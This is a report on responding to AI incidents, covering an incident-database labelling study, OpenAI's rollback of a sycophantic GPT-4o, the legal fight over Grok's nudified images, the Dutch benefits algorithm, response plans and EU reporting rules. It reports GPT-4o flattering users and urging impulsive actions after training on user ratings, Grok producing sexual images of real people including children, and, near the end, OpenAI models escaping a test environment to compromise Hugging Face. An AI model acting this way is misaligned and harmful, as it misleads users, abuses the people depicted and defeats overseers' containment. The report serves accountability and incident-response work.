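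Investigations appeared in 42.8% of entries from the AI Incident Database, 32.8% from AIAAIC and 30.1% from the OECD's monitor, excluding entries in which the model found no response. The exclusion matters most for the OECD's monitor, where the model found no response in 35% of entries. Including these entries lowers the OECD share to 19.5%, but lowers the AI Incident Database share only to 40.2%. Some of the excluded articles did not describe an AI incident, so the fairest figure lies somewhere between the shares with and without them.

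### How reliable the labels are

Two people labelled 300 of the entries without seeing the model's labels or each other's. The researchers measured agreement by dividing the number of labels two readers shared by the number of different labels they used between them. If one reader chose "investigation" and "restriction" and the other chose "investigation" and "compensation", they shared one label out of three, a score of 0.33.

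Across all 300 entries, the two people's labels had an agreement score of 0.66. The model's labels scored 0.76 against one person's and 0.81 against the other's, so the model labelled about as consistently as a person would. All the shares in the table are approximate, because the two people chose identical labels for only 81 entries.

The test was also narrow. Both people worked from the model's list of actions, not from the articles, and like the model they saw only the names of the 32 types, without definitions. To check the lists, Popchanovska and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, compare 375 listed actions with their source articles. It rated 86.7% of the actions as faithful. Most of the others left out a hedge or the name of whoever made the claim.

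Two of the study's own examples show how labels can be wrong. An entry about ChatGPT falsely describing a Norwegian man as having killed two of his sons has the label for restricting a system, but the restriction in the article was Apple's suspension of an unrelated news summary tool. The owner of the technology site CNET paused AI-written articles after readers found errors in them, but neither of the two entries about that case has the label.

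### What one news article leaves out

For each incident, the researchers used the first report, source or article linked in the database. An early article can describe an apology or a suspended feature, but not a court order issued a year later. Slow responses such as compensation are therefore probably more common than the table shows.

Some incidents are counted more than once because duplicates across the three databases were not removed. A Canadian tribunal's ruling on Air Canada's chatbot, for example, appears in all three. Well-known cases are more likely to appear in several databases, so they may be overrepresented.

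Companies also fix many faults without telling anyone. The news seldom covers a retrained model or a changed internal rule but often covers lawsuits, so the legal and financial shares are probably too high. Denial is probably undercounted, since a company that stays silent gives journalists little to report.

The most serious limitation is that nobody checked what the responses achieved. The labels do not distinguish a promise from a completed repair. CNET, for example, told its staff one January that it would stop using AI to write articles, but by February it was reportedly preparing to start again. Finding out whether a response worked requires following individual cases for longer.

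### Rolling back GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

| Date in 2025 | Stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Warning | Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI decided to launch it. |
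| 24 and 25 April | Release | OpenAI gave the update to all users over two days. |
| 26 and 27 April | Detection | Staff watched early use and feedback, and by Sunday they saw that the model was not behaving as intended. |
| 27 April, late evening | First action | OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives. |
| 28 April | Rollback | OpenAI began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. |
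| 2 May | Explanation | OpenAI published an account of its mistakes and promised changes. |

The fault came from the way OpenAI trained the update. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals can measure whether an answer is correct, safe or helpful, and their weights determine which answers score highest overall. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

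Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5. OpenAI did not publish its real weights. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

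Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. The small number of users OpenAI gave it to also seemed to like it. The only evidence against launching was the testers' unease, most of which concerned tone and style. OpenAI launched the model and later called the decision "the wrong call". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes that the biggest mistake was overruling the testers because of the automated tests and the user trial.

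OpenAI gave the user trial too much weight. It had rewarded the model in training for pleasing users and then judged it partly by the same standard, so a flattering model would pass the trial even if its advice was bad.

It is harder to say how much weight the testers' doubts should have had. OpenAI did not disclose how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well. If that happened often, stopping a launch over any such doubt would block many good updates. A sensible compromise would be to respond to a doubt with a further test aimed at it. Here that might have meant giving the old and new models the same bad plans and counting how often each approved them.

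OpenAI's change to the system prompt reduced much of the harm within hours, and its rollback then removed the faulty model. OpenAI could take both steps without knowing the cause, which it was still investigating days later. A rollback requires a working earlier version, and a response plan should provide the means to restore it.

When OpenAI withdrew the update to remove the flattery, it also withdrew attempts to improve memory and use fresher data. The old version was not free of sycophancy either, since staff had been discussing the problem in GPT-4o for some time.

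The rollback could not undo conversations that had already taken place. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in 100,000 of them had acted on bad advice during those days, that would be 5,000 people. Neither of OpenAI's two posts mentions trying to find or warn such users.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, to let some users opt in to trying a model early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Most importantly, it promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as grounds for stopping a launch even when the measurements look good. Under this rule, the testers' doubts would have counted formally in the April launch decision. Managers must still decide how strong a doubt must be to stop a launch, and they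 will face the same pressure to release a model that users like.

### Restricting Grok

OpenAI acted before any regulator made it do so. The dispute over Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, went differently. Grok is built into X, a social network Musk also controls. On 29 December 2025, xAI launched an image-editing feature, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026). Users began asking Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle cites a figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of at least 23,000 abusive images of children.

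X first responded at the start of January, when its safety account warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). The warning put the responsibility on users and did not change the feature. Jaruszewski (2026) reported in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* that on 7 January Grok was still producing sexualised images of well-known women and of minors.

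The British communications regulator, Ofcom, had already contacted X on 5 January and demanded an explanation by 9 January, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. X met the deadline, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. X then announced technical measures to stop users from turning pictures of people into explicit images. On 15 January, Ofcom called this a "welcome development" but kept its investigation open, according to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

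Outsiders then tested the new limits. Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that fights online sexual abuse, took X and xAI to court in Amsterdam. Shortly before the hearing, it used Grok to produce a video of an undressed person, according to The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent*. In Britain, Ofcom planned to audit Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom's October update on the case gives no results from the audit.

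A single prohibited video proves that the limits could fail, but measuring how often they failed takes many attempts. If a tester made 300 varied attempts to get past the limits and none succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million attempts by users would produce 10,000 successes. A company that announces a new limit should therefore also publish how many attempts its own testers made and how many succeeded.

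The Amsterdam court ruled against X and xAI without needing such a rate. The companies pointed to their terms of service and technical measures, but the judge found that Offlimits had raised reasonable doubt about whether these worked. The Record's *Dutch court threatens xAI with fines Grok nudification* reports that the judge accepted that X had done some work on the problem. On 26 March 2026 the court banned the companies from generating or distributing sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit permission. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) reports that the court also barred X from offering Grok on its platform while the breach continued.

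The penalty for not complying with the order is €100,000 a day, up to a cap of €10 million. PPC Land reports that the cap applies separately to each of three companies. The order also requires X and xAI to tell Offlimits in writing how they have complied, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory.

Offlimits (2026) argues that the ban works worldwide in practice because Grok does not check where the person in a picture lives, so the companies cannot comply by blocking the feature only for Dutch users. This holds as long as Grok makes no such check, but the order itself protects only people in the Netherlands.

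Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch court orders X, Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content*, describes the ruling as the first binding European injunction of this kind against an AI image generator. Offlimits went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly, but the order still came 87 days after xAI launched the feature.

A regulator with the right powers can act sooner. In 2023, after a data breach had exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and gave it 20 days to report what it had done. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, corrected several of the violations and restored the service that spring, while maintaining that it had complied with the law. The authority kept investigating after the service resumed. Popchanovska and colleagues use this case as an example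 of a complete cycle of control.

Ofcom's investigation covers X, the network that offers Grok, but not xAI, the company that develops it, because Ofcom determined in February 2026 that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case. On 14 October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had also found that some unverified accounts could see pornography despite X's age checks, but X fixed this at once and Ofcom set that part aside without a finding. Eleven months after the images appeared, Ofcom had not reached even a provisional decision. If it eventually finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

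### Who answers for Grok's images

In the United States, xAI and two state attorneys general disagree about who is responsible for sexual images generated with Grok. In July 2026, xAI sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material, its first case against a user (Stanciuc, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, 2026). In November, Scripps News reported that two state attorneys general had sued several of Musk's companies (*Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). The states, Virginia and Oregon (Outlook India, *'Weak Safeguards Were A Feature'*, 2026), argue that the companies avoided safeguards when they designed and launched Grok (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026).

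Around 1 December, New Mexico then sued Musk personally as well as the companies, alleging that they ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Both sides could be partly right, because a user can commit a crime with a tool that its maker should have designed differently.

So far, courts have mainly ruled on whether limits may apply while the main disputes continue. In September, a federal judge let Minnesota's ban on AI-generated fake nudes stay in force during xAI's constitutional challenge (Nieuws.nl, *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota*, 2026). In Britain, the MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026).

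An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed it, since the EU's Digital Services Act already requires X to assess and reduce the risks of its service. X never assessed Grok in its three annual risk reports, and in one of them it rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The European Commission is still investigating.

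She is right that X had a duty it could have met before any image existed. The Amsterdam ruling also came months before the new ban, so a judge could act without the ban. But a duty to assess risk applies to large platforms, and some makers of such tools do not run a large platform. A direct ban can also reach those makers if somebody enforces it.

None of these steps recovers images that people have already saved and shared, and the person shown may not know the images exist. A restriction does not remove known copies or help victims, which are separate tasks.

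### Compensation in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Compensation is simplest when one person can prove one loss. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his journey, and the airline refused the refund. Popchanovska and colleagues report that a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was legally separate from the company and responsible for itself.

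The Dutch childcare benefits scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, whose losses were much harder to count. The tax administration paid the benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether parents were entitled to it. For years it accused parents of fraud over minor errors and reclaimed sums that many could not repay.

| Year | Stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Harm | The tax administration stopped payments to about 300 families who used one childminding agency. This was one of many such actions. |
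| 2017 | Detection | The National Ombudsman criticised its treatment of these families as disproportionate. |
| 2019 | Change in the law's interpretation | The highest administrative court gave up the strict reading that it had long upheld. |
| 2020 | Decision | A parliamentary inquiry condemned the treatment of parents, and the government promised each victim at least €30,000. |
| 2021 | Political aftermath | The government resigned. |
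| 2023 | Deadline | Applications for compensation closed at the end of the year. |

An algorithm caused part of this harm. From 2013, a risk model scored applications and sent those with the highest scores to an employee for review. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found this discriminatory in 2020 and fined the tax administration €2.75 million the following year. Amnesty International found in 2021 that the reviewing employees received no explanation of why an application had scored highly, so they could not easily tell when the model was wrong.

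The debts were also large because, under the strict reading of the law, a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share of the childcare costs lost her benefit for the whole year. Suppose a parent's childcare cost €12,000 in a year. She received €10,000 in benefit and had to pay the other €2,000 herself, but could prove only €1,500 of her share. Under the strict reading, she owed €10,000. Under a proportionate reading, she had proved €11,500 of the total cost, or 95.8%, so she kept 95.8% of the benefit and owed about €417.

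Officials also chose some targets without the model. When they suspected a childminding agency of fraud, they could stop payments to all its customers at once, as they did with the 300 families. They then refused repayment plans to many parents they had labelled as fraudulent or grossly negligent.

Removing the model would have made the choice of whom to check less discriminatory, but a parent caught by a manual check would still have owed €10,000. Changing only the rule would have cut her debt by 96% but left the unequal checks in place. The number of people who received compensation is not a count of the people the model harmed.

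### Why repayment took so long

By the end of 2024, nearly 70,000 parents had applied and the government had recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims. It had set aside about €500 million in early 2020, before it promised the flat payment, but by 2023 it expected the whole operation to cost more than €5 billion. Flat payments of €30,000 to 40,000 parents account for only €1.2 billion of that. The rest covers further damages, cancelled debts, payments to the parents' children and the cost of running the scheme.

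The government had tried to save time with the flat payment, since officials needed only to decide whether a parent was a victim, not to calculate the loss. But the sum was generous for a parent who once had to repay €3,000 and far too little for one who lost a house. It also gave people with weak claims a good reason to apply, and officials had to examine those applications too.

Parents with larger losses could apply for more compensation, which required an individual assessment. Officials had to reconstruct events from old and incomplete files and judge whether reclaiming the benefit had caused a later eviction, illness or job loss. Many parents waited years for an answer. The government eventually added other routes, including one in which a foundation helps parents tell their story and uses it to work out an amount. This route requires less paperwork but leaves more uncertainty about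 each loss.

The delay caused further harm, because debts grew during the more than three years between the Ombudsman's report and the promise of €30,000. An organisation can limit this harm by pausing debt collection as soon as serious doubt arises. A pause costs little, and collection can resume if the debt proves correct. The organisation should also keep the records behind each decision, because without them neither side can later prove what happened.

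### What each response could repair

| | GPT-4o | Grok | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main response | Rollback | Technical limits, then a court order | Compensation and cancelled debts |
| Time from the start of the harm | 4 days | 17 days to the limits, 87 to the order | At least 6 years |
| What it repaired | The model's behaviour in new conversations | Part of the risk of new images | Part of the financial loss |
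| What it could not undo | Decisions people made on bad advice | Copies of existing images and the distress they cause | Years of debt and their effects on families |

OpenAI's rollback was the fastest and most complete response, largely because the company controlled the system, had an earlier version and agreed that something was wrong. X and xAI also controlled their system and could have switched off the editing feature on the first day. They kept it available with limits instead, so any gap in those limits could lead to another victim. The Dutch tax administration had no earlier version to restore, because its harshness came from the law and its own practices.

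Speed also affects how much is left to repair. If OpenAI had taken six years, it might have faced claims as complicated as the Dutch ones. But an organisation that ends a harm quickly can overlook the people already affected. OpenAI could have shown everyone who used the model that weekend a notice advising them to reconsider any major decision the model had encouraged. The Dutch government had names and addresses, but many of the people in Grok's images had never used Grok, so X would have had to search for the images and identify the people in them before it could offer help.

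## What response plans contain and how one is built

To stop a harmful system within hours, an organisation's staff must already know who is allowed to switch it off and what to use instead. A response plan sets roles, thresholds and authority for all incidents, while a playbook lists the steps for one type, such as a biased hiring tool or a chatbot that reveals private data.

### Three published plans

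The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) comes from an industry project and is mainly for security teams. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan* is a ten-page template that any public agency can fill in. The *AI Incident Response Playbook Template* from Virginia's Office of Data Governance and Analytics (ODGA) is shorter and is for state agencies.

All three follow the cycle that cybersecurity teams use: prepare, detect, contain, recover and learn. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published the best-known version, replaced it with six broader functions in 2025. The Coalition and San José still organize their plans by the older phases.

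| | Coalition for Secure AI | City of San José | Virginia ODGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | A listed type of incident, but no sample playbook covers it | Staff must report even a suspicion; bias that causes harm is high-risk | A possible cause to investigate, with no severity level of its own |
| Who can stop the system | An incident commander, after consulting lawyers | The response team | The system's owner |
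| Deadlines | A review within two weeks of resolution | None for the response | From one hour to 20 business days |
| Decisions already made | Not among the recovery steps | Not among the recovery steps | Staff reverse them "if needed" |

The Coalition recommends that organisations keep a playbook for bias, and counts opacity as an incident when nobody can justify a decision in a regulated field. But its six sample playbooks all deal with attacks, such as poisoned training data or stolen cloud credentials. Its list of details to log includes the prompt, the model's answer and the model version, but not the affected person's group or what staff then decided. A company that logged only the listed details could not calculate a selection rate.

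San José's template is the most sensitive to bias. Staff are to err on the side of finding harm whenever there is a plausible argument for it. But its definition of a near miss is too narrow because it excludes cases where a safeguard prevented the harm as designed. If a recruiter's check caught a wrongly rejected applicant, the agency would not count the event, so it would not learn how often it depends on that check.

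The severity levels in Virginia's template depend heavily on how many people's personal information reached an unauthorised AI system, with 100 or more counting as critical. They work less well for wrong decisions. In one example, a fraud model wrongly flags 50 benefit applications and delays them. The template rates this as level 2, which covers inaccurate output that staff caught before it affected decisions, but it places significantly inaccurate automated decisions about benefits in level 1. An agency that adopts the template should resolve this inconsistency before it has to classify a real case.

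### A biased tool with nothing broken

In an invented example, a logistics company buys a tool that scores job applications. Applicants above a threshold get an interview, and the rest get an automatic rejection. In one quarter, 400 people from each of two groups apply.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants without a long career gap | 360 | 252 |
| Selected | 120 | 84 |
| Applicants with a long career gap | 40 | 148 |
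| Selected | 0 | 0 |
| Overall selection rate | 30% | 21% |

The impact ratio is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.70. In each group, the tool selects a third of the applicants without a long gap and none of those with one. A year earlier, only 64 applicants in group B had such a gap, so the same tool selected 112 applicants from that group and the ratio was 0.93. The company then began advertising to people returning to work.

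The security cycle fits this case poorly. Nobody broke in, the software does what its supplier designed it to do, and the problem grew with the applicant pool instead of starting on a particular day. Each rejection looks reasonable on its own. Restoring an earlier version would not help, because it has the same rule, and repairing the tool would not give applicants the interviews they had missed.

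The cycle is still useful if the company changes what it looks for and what it restores. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) recommends judging readiness by observability, which is how well staff can see what a system is doing, and controllability, which is how precisely they can limit it. It warns that organisations lacking these abilities may have to shut down far more than necessary. The logistics company needs to be able to see selection rates by group and to stop automatic rejections without closing its application website.

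### The inventory and the supplier's contract

The company starts by listing every system that affects people. For each one it records the owner, supplier, version, purpose and settings, and what staff would use if it stopped. This takes some searching, because a scoring feature may sit inside ordinary recruitment software that nobody thinks of as AI.

Next, staff write down the harms they can foresee and how they would notice each one. The hiring tool might reject good candidates, reject one group more often, or shut out people who use a screen reader. The company might also be unable to tell an applicant why the tool rejected them. Staff can find a gap between groups by comparing selection rates, but probably only tests with real screen readers will reveal a form that some people cannot complete.

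The company then checks whether its contract lets it do what the plan requires. It needs access to scores and logs, notice of updates, a copy or continued use of earlier versions, permission to run test applications, and a named contact who must answer within a day. The Coalition for Secure AI makes the provider responsible for the model's robustness and the organisation using the model responsible for detecting incidents. This division works only if the provider gives the organisation enough data to detect them.

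A right to run tests lets the logistics company remove the career gap from a rejected application, score it again and see whether the result changes. Without that right, the company might know that its ratio was 0.70 but have to wait for the supplier to explain it.

### Complaints and monitoring thresholds

Complaints can reveal harms that no one thought to measure. San José's template lets staff, contractors, residents and outside organisations report incidents by email. The logistics company can include an email address for complaints in every rejection message, and should send test complaints to check that they reach someone who can act. But rejected applicants cannot see how the tool treated other applicants, so few will be able to report a pattern. Recruiters can more easily notice that they have stopped seeing people with career gaps.

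To monitor selection rates, the company needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. It can ask applicants to volunteer this information and keep it from recruiters. An amendment to the EU's AI Act made this easier in July 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, providers and deployers of any AI system may now, as an exception, process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment does not require them to look for bias.

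A ratio alone does not show whether a gap might be due to chance. A common test divides the difference between two selection rates by the amount of random variation to expect:

**z = (rate A − rate B) ÷ √[p × (1 − p) × (1/number in A + 1/number in B)]**

Here p is the overall selection rate. In the example, p is 204 ÷ 800, or 25.5%, and the expected variation is 3.1 percentage points. The gap of 9 points gives a z of about 2.9. If the tool treated the groups alike, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise about 0.35% of the time. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.55 to 0.89, so there is strong evidence of a gap but weaker evidence that the true ratio is below 0.8.

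The company must also choose how large z has to be before it acts. Suppose it compares five pairs of groups every quarter, which makes 20 tests a year. If it acts whenever z reaches 1.96, and the tests are treated as independent, a tool with no true gaps between groups would set off at least one false alarm in about 64% of years. Raising the threshold to 2.58 cuts this to 18%, but it also lowers the chance that a single quarter's test detects a true gap of 30% against 21%, from about 83% to 63%.

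Setting different thresholds for minor and disruptive responses reduces this problem. Reading some files takes little time, so a low ratio is reason enough to do it. Suspending the tool is more disruptive and can require stronger evidence.

### When the statistical alarm stays silent

A smaller employer uses the same tool and receives 40 applications from each group in a quarter. The tool selects 12 people from group A and 8 from group B. The ratio is 0.67, slightly worse than at the larger company, but z is only about 1.0 and the 95% interval runs from 0.31 to 1.45. If every quarter had the same result, the employer would need seven quarters of combined data to reach a z of 2.58.

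Acting on the ratio alone would not work here either, because with so few applicants the ratio would fall below 0.8 by chance in about half of all quarters, even if the tool treated both groups alike.

The employer can learn more by reading the files. At ten minutes each, all 80 would take about 13 hours, and the reader should not see the tool's scores or decisions until afterwards. Suppose 4 applicants in group A and 16 in group B have long career gaps, and the tool rejected all 20 but selected 20 of the other 60. If career gaps made no difference, this would happen only about once in 800 times.

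The same 80 files therefore contain weak evidence of a difference between groups but strong evidence of the rule that causes it. A reader who compares dozens of characteristics will find some striking patterns by chance, so the employer should confirm the rule by changing the career gap in a few applications and scoring them again. A small employer should read files this way every quarter, whether or not an alarm has gone off.

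### Severity and the authority to stop

The logistics company turns its thresholds into levels, each with a person who must act.

| Level | Trigger | Who acts | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | The ratio is below 0.8, or someone makes a specific complaint | The tool's owner | Reads a sample of files within five working days |
| Serious | The ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 2.58, or the files confirm a harmful rule | The head of recruitment | Stops automatic rejections the same day |
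| Critical | Rejections continue after an order to stop, or the tool endangers someone's safety | The chief executive | Disconnects the tool entirely |

A ratio of 0.70 with a z of 2.9 is serious. It would probably be high-risk under San José's template, which lists employment as a critical area of life. Virginia's levels are harder to apply because they depend on "significant inaccuracy", and this tool followed its own rule exactly.

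The plan names a deputy for each person who must act and lists telephone numbers, which are also kept on paper. It should also state that the head of recruitment can pause the system before anyone has found the cause or proved discrimination, because the easier a pause is to reverse, the less evidence and approval it should need. In the Coalition's sample table of roles, lawyers are consulted before a model goes offline. That makes sense for a system that a hospital depends on, but pausing this one only makes some applicants wait longer for an answer.

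### A tested fallback and preserved evidence

Once automatic rejections stop, recruiters have to read the applications. At 800 a quarter and ten minutes each, this takes about ten hours a week. The company should try manual review for a week before any incident, to find out whether recruiters have the time and can open the files without the tool. It should also measure the recruiters' selection rates, because their decisions may be biased too, as Amsterdam found with its caseworkers. If recruiters can still see the tool's scores, they may repeat its decisions.

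Before changing anything, staff save the applications, scores, reasons and final decisions as evidence, along with the tool's version, threshold and settings. For a chatbot, they also save its exact answer. Microsoft points out that the usual practice of replaying an incident and patching the fault doesn't work when the same prompt can produce a different answer the next day.

San José's template includes a log of who handled each piece of evidence, when and where. The company also needs to suspend automatic deletion, since an applicant may bring a claim months later.

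### Notices and redress

The company could meet Virginia's deadlines for most of the response.

| Deadline in Virginia's template | What the logistics company does |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | Stops automatic rejections and saves the evidence |
| 4 hours | Counts 596 rejected applicants and calls the supplier |
| 48 hours | Tells all 596 that recruiters will look at their applications again |
| 5 business days | Finds the rule by removing career gaps and scoring the applications again |
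| 10 business days | Rereads the 188 applications with long gaps and offers interviews |
| 20 business days | Reviews the response and updates the plan |

Virginia's notice template includes an apology and covers what happened, what information was involved, what the agency is doing, what rights people have and whom to contact. After 48 hours the company doesn't know whom the tool wrongly rejected, but it can tell applicants that it found a large difference between groups and paused the tool. It should also tell them whether they need to do anything.

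Because the company chooses files by career gap, it doesn't have to favour either group. Recruiters reread 40 applications from group A and 148 from group B, which takes about 31 hours. If they select a third, as the tool did among other applicants, about 13 more people in group A and 49 in group B get interviews. Both groups then have a selection rate of about 33%.

Some of the jobs will already have gone to someone else. If one in five interviews leads to a job, about 12 of those 62 people would have been hired, but nobody can tell which 12. The company could offer all 62 an interview for the next similar vacancy, or compensation for the lost chance if no such vacancy opens. It should agree in advance who can approve these payments and whether the supplier contributes.

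### Conditions for restart

The Coalition recommends checking a repaired model against performance and fairness thresholds before fully deploying it. Deleting career gaps from the inputs may not be enough, because employment dates could act as a proxy for them. The company therefore has to measure the results again.

Suppose the supplier's new version selects 120 people from each group in the original 800 files. The ratio is 1, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 1.24, which just rules out a ratio below 0.8. If it selects 120 from one group and 108 from the other, the ratio is 0.90, but the interval starts at 0.72. Ruling out a ratio below 0.8 would then take about 1,400 files from each group, or nearly a year's applications.

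The supplier must not have used these files to develop the correction. The new version should also score incoming applications in the background before the company uses it to decide any of them. The company restarts the tool only if the new version meets the agreed limits for both bias and missed candidates, and a named manager approves. If there is no clear result after a fixed period, the company should drop the tool.

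None of this can be done within Virginia's ten business days for remediation, which cover both reversing decisions and retraining models. A plan should set a short deadline for helping the people affected but no deadline for putting the system back into use.

### Reporting a serious incident in the EU

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator in the country where the incident occurred. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the final deadlines.

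| Incident | Latest report after the provider or deployer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| Someone's death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

Violations of fundamental rights count as serious incidents, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example, and a discriminatory hiring tool also seems to qualify. If the tool harmed applicants in several EU countries, it might count as a widespread infringement, which must be reported within two days.

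It is less clear when a company becomes aware of such an incident. A z of 2.9 shows a difference between groups but not that the difference is unlawful, and lawyers may need more than fifteen days to settle that. It is safest to count from the alarm and use the option to send an incomplete first report. A z of 1.0 would hardly count as awareness, but a confirmed rule against career gaps might.

The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it has told the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Pausing the tool doesn't affect that evaluation, but retraining the only copy might, so the provider should keep the faulty version intact.

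The start date of the Article 73 reporting duty is uncertain for the same reason as the start date of the Article 86 right to an explanation. Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems have been delayed. The supplier of a hiring tool therefore probably has no duty to report under Article 73 before 2 December 2027. The law firm Pinsent Masons also lists incident reporting among the delayed obligations for high-risk systems.

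Many existing tools may remain exempt from the duty for longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk requirements apply to systems on the market before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Public authorities' systems have separate rules.

The Commission's guidance is also late. It was due by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft and a reporting form that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The Future of Privacy Forum reported in summer 2026 that there was still no final version.

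The most capable general-purpose models come under Article 55 instead. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI disclosed this to the EU's AI Office and the public, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026).

### Who reports when developer and deployer differ

In the hiring example, the supplier must report under Article 73, but the logistics company will probably discover the problem first. Article 26 requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to tell the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authority. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it must report in the provider's place.

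The deadline can start on the day the deployer becomes aware. If the logistics company discussed the alarm for ten days before calling its supplier, it might have only five left to report. The contract should require each side to tell the other within a day and specify who drafts the report. It should not let the supplier forbid the logistics company from contacting the authority.

If the supplier built the hiring tool on a general-purpose model it also developed, the report normally goes to the AI Office instead. An organisation that builds its own tool has the duties of both provider and deployer.

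### A shorter deadline in Virginia

Virginia's template gives state agencies 24 hours to report a violation of the Government Data Collection and Dissemination Practices Act to the state's data office and attorney general. One of its examples of a violation is an agency that trains a model on benefit records without giving the required notice. The deadline is much shorter than the EU's usual 15 days, but it covers how an agency handles personal data, not whether a model treats people unfairly.

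The private logistics company would not have this duty. The Coalition notes that every US state has a law on notifying people of data breaches, but the hiring tool did not leak any data. An American employer could therefore have a clear deadline for reporting a stolen list of applicants, but no deadline under these laws for reporting that its tool had rejected 188 of them for career gaps.

### A separate plan or an extension

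A company with working security, privacy and complaints procedures should usually extend them to cover AI incidents, because staff often cannot tell at first what kind of incident they have. The Japan AI Safety Institute notes that many AI incidents first appear as ordinary cybersecurity incidents, and presents its approach as an addition to existing procedures. If a chatbot reveals customers' records, the company may need its security team, privacy lawyers and public relations staff within the same hour. Separate plans could assign the same incident different severity levels and put different people in charge.

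A procedure built to find attackers can miss bias. A security team that sees no intrusion may close the case, while complaints staff answer each rejected applicant individually and never compare the complaints. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked incident-response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness among security measures, so the ranking is of limited help in planning for bias. Some of the paper's authors also work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

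The logistics company can keep one reporting address, one set of severity levels and one list of people with authority, and add a bias playbook that belongs to the recruitment department. Recruitment staff have the applications and, unlike the security team, can offer interviews. A developer with many models, or an organisation whose existing procedures don't work, may need a dedicated AI response team. San José's template lets an agency create new jobs or give the roles to its IT or cybersecurity staff.

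## Surveys and exercises that test readiness

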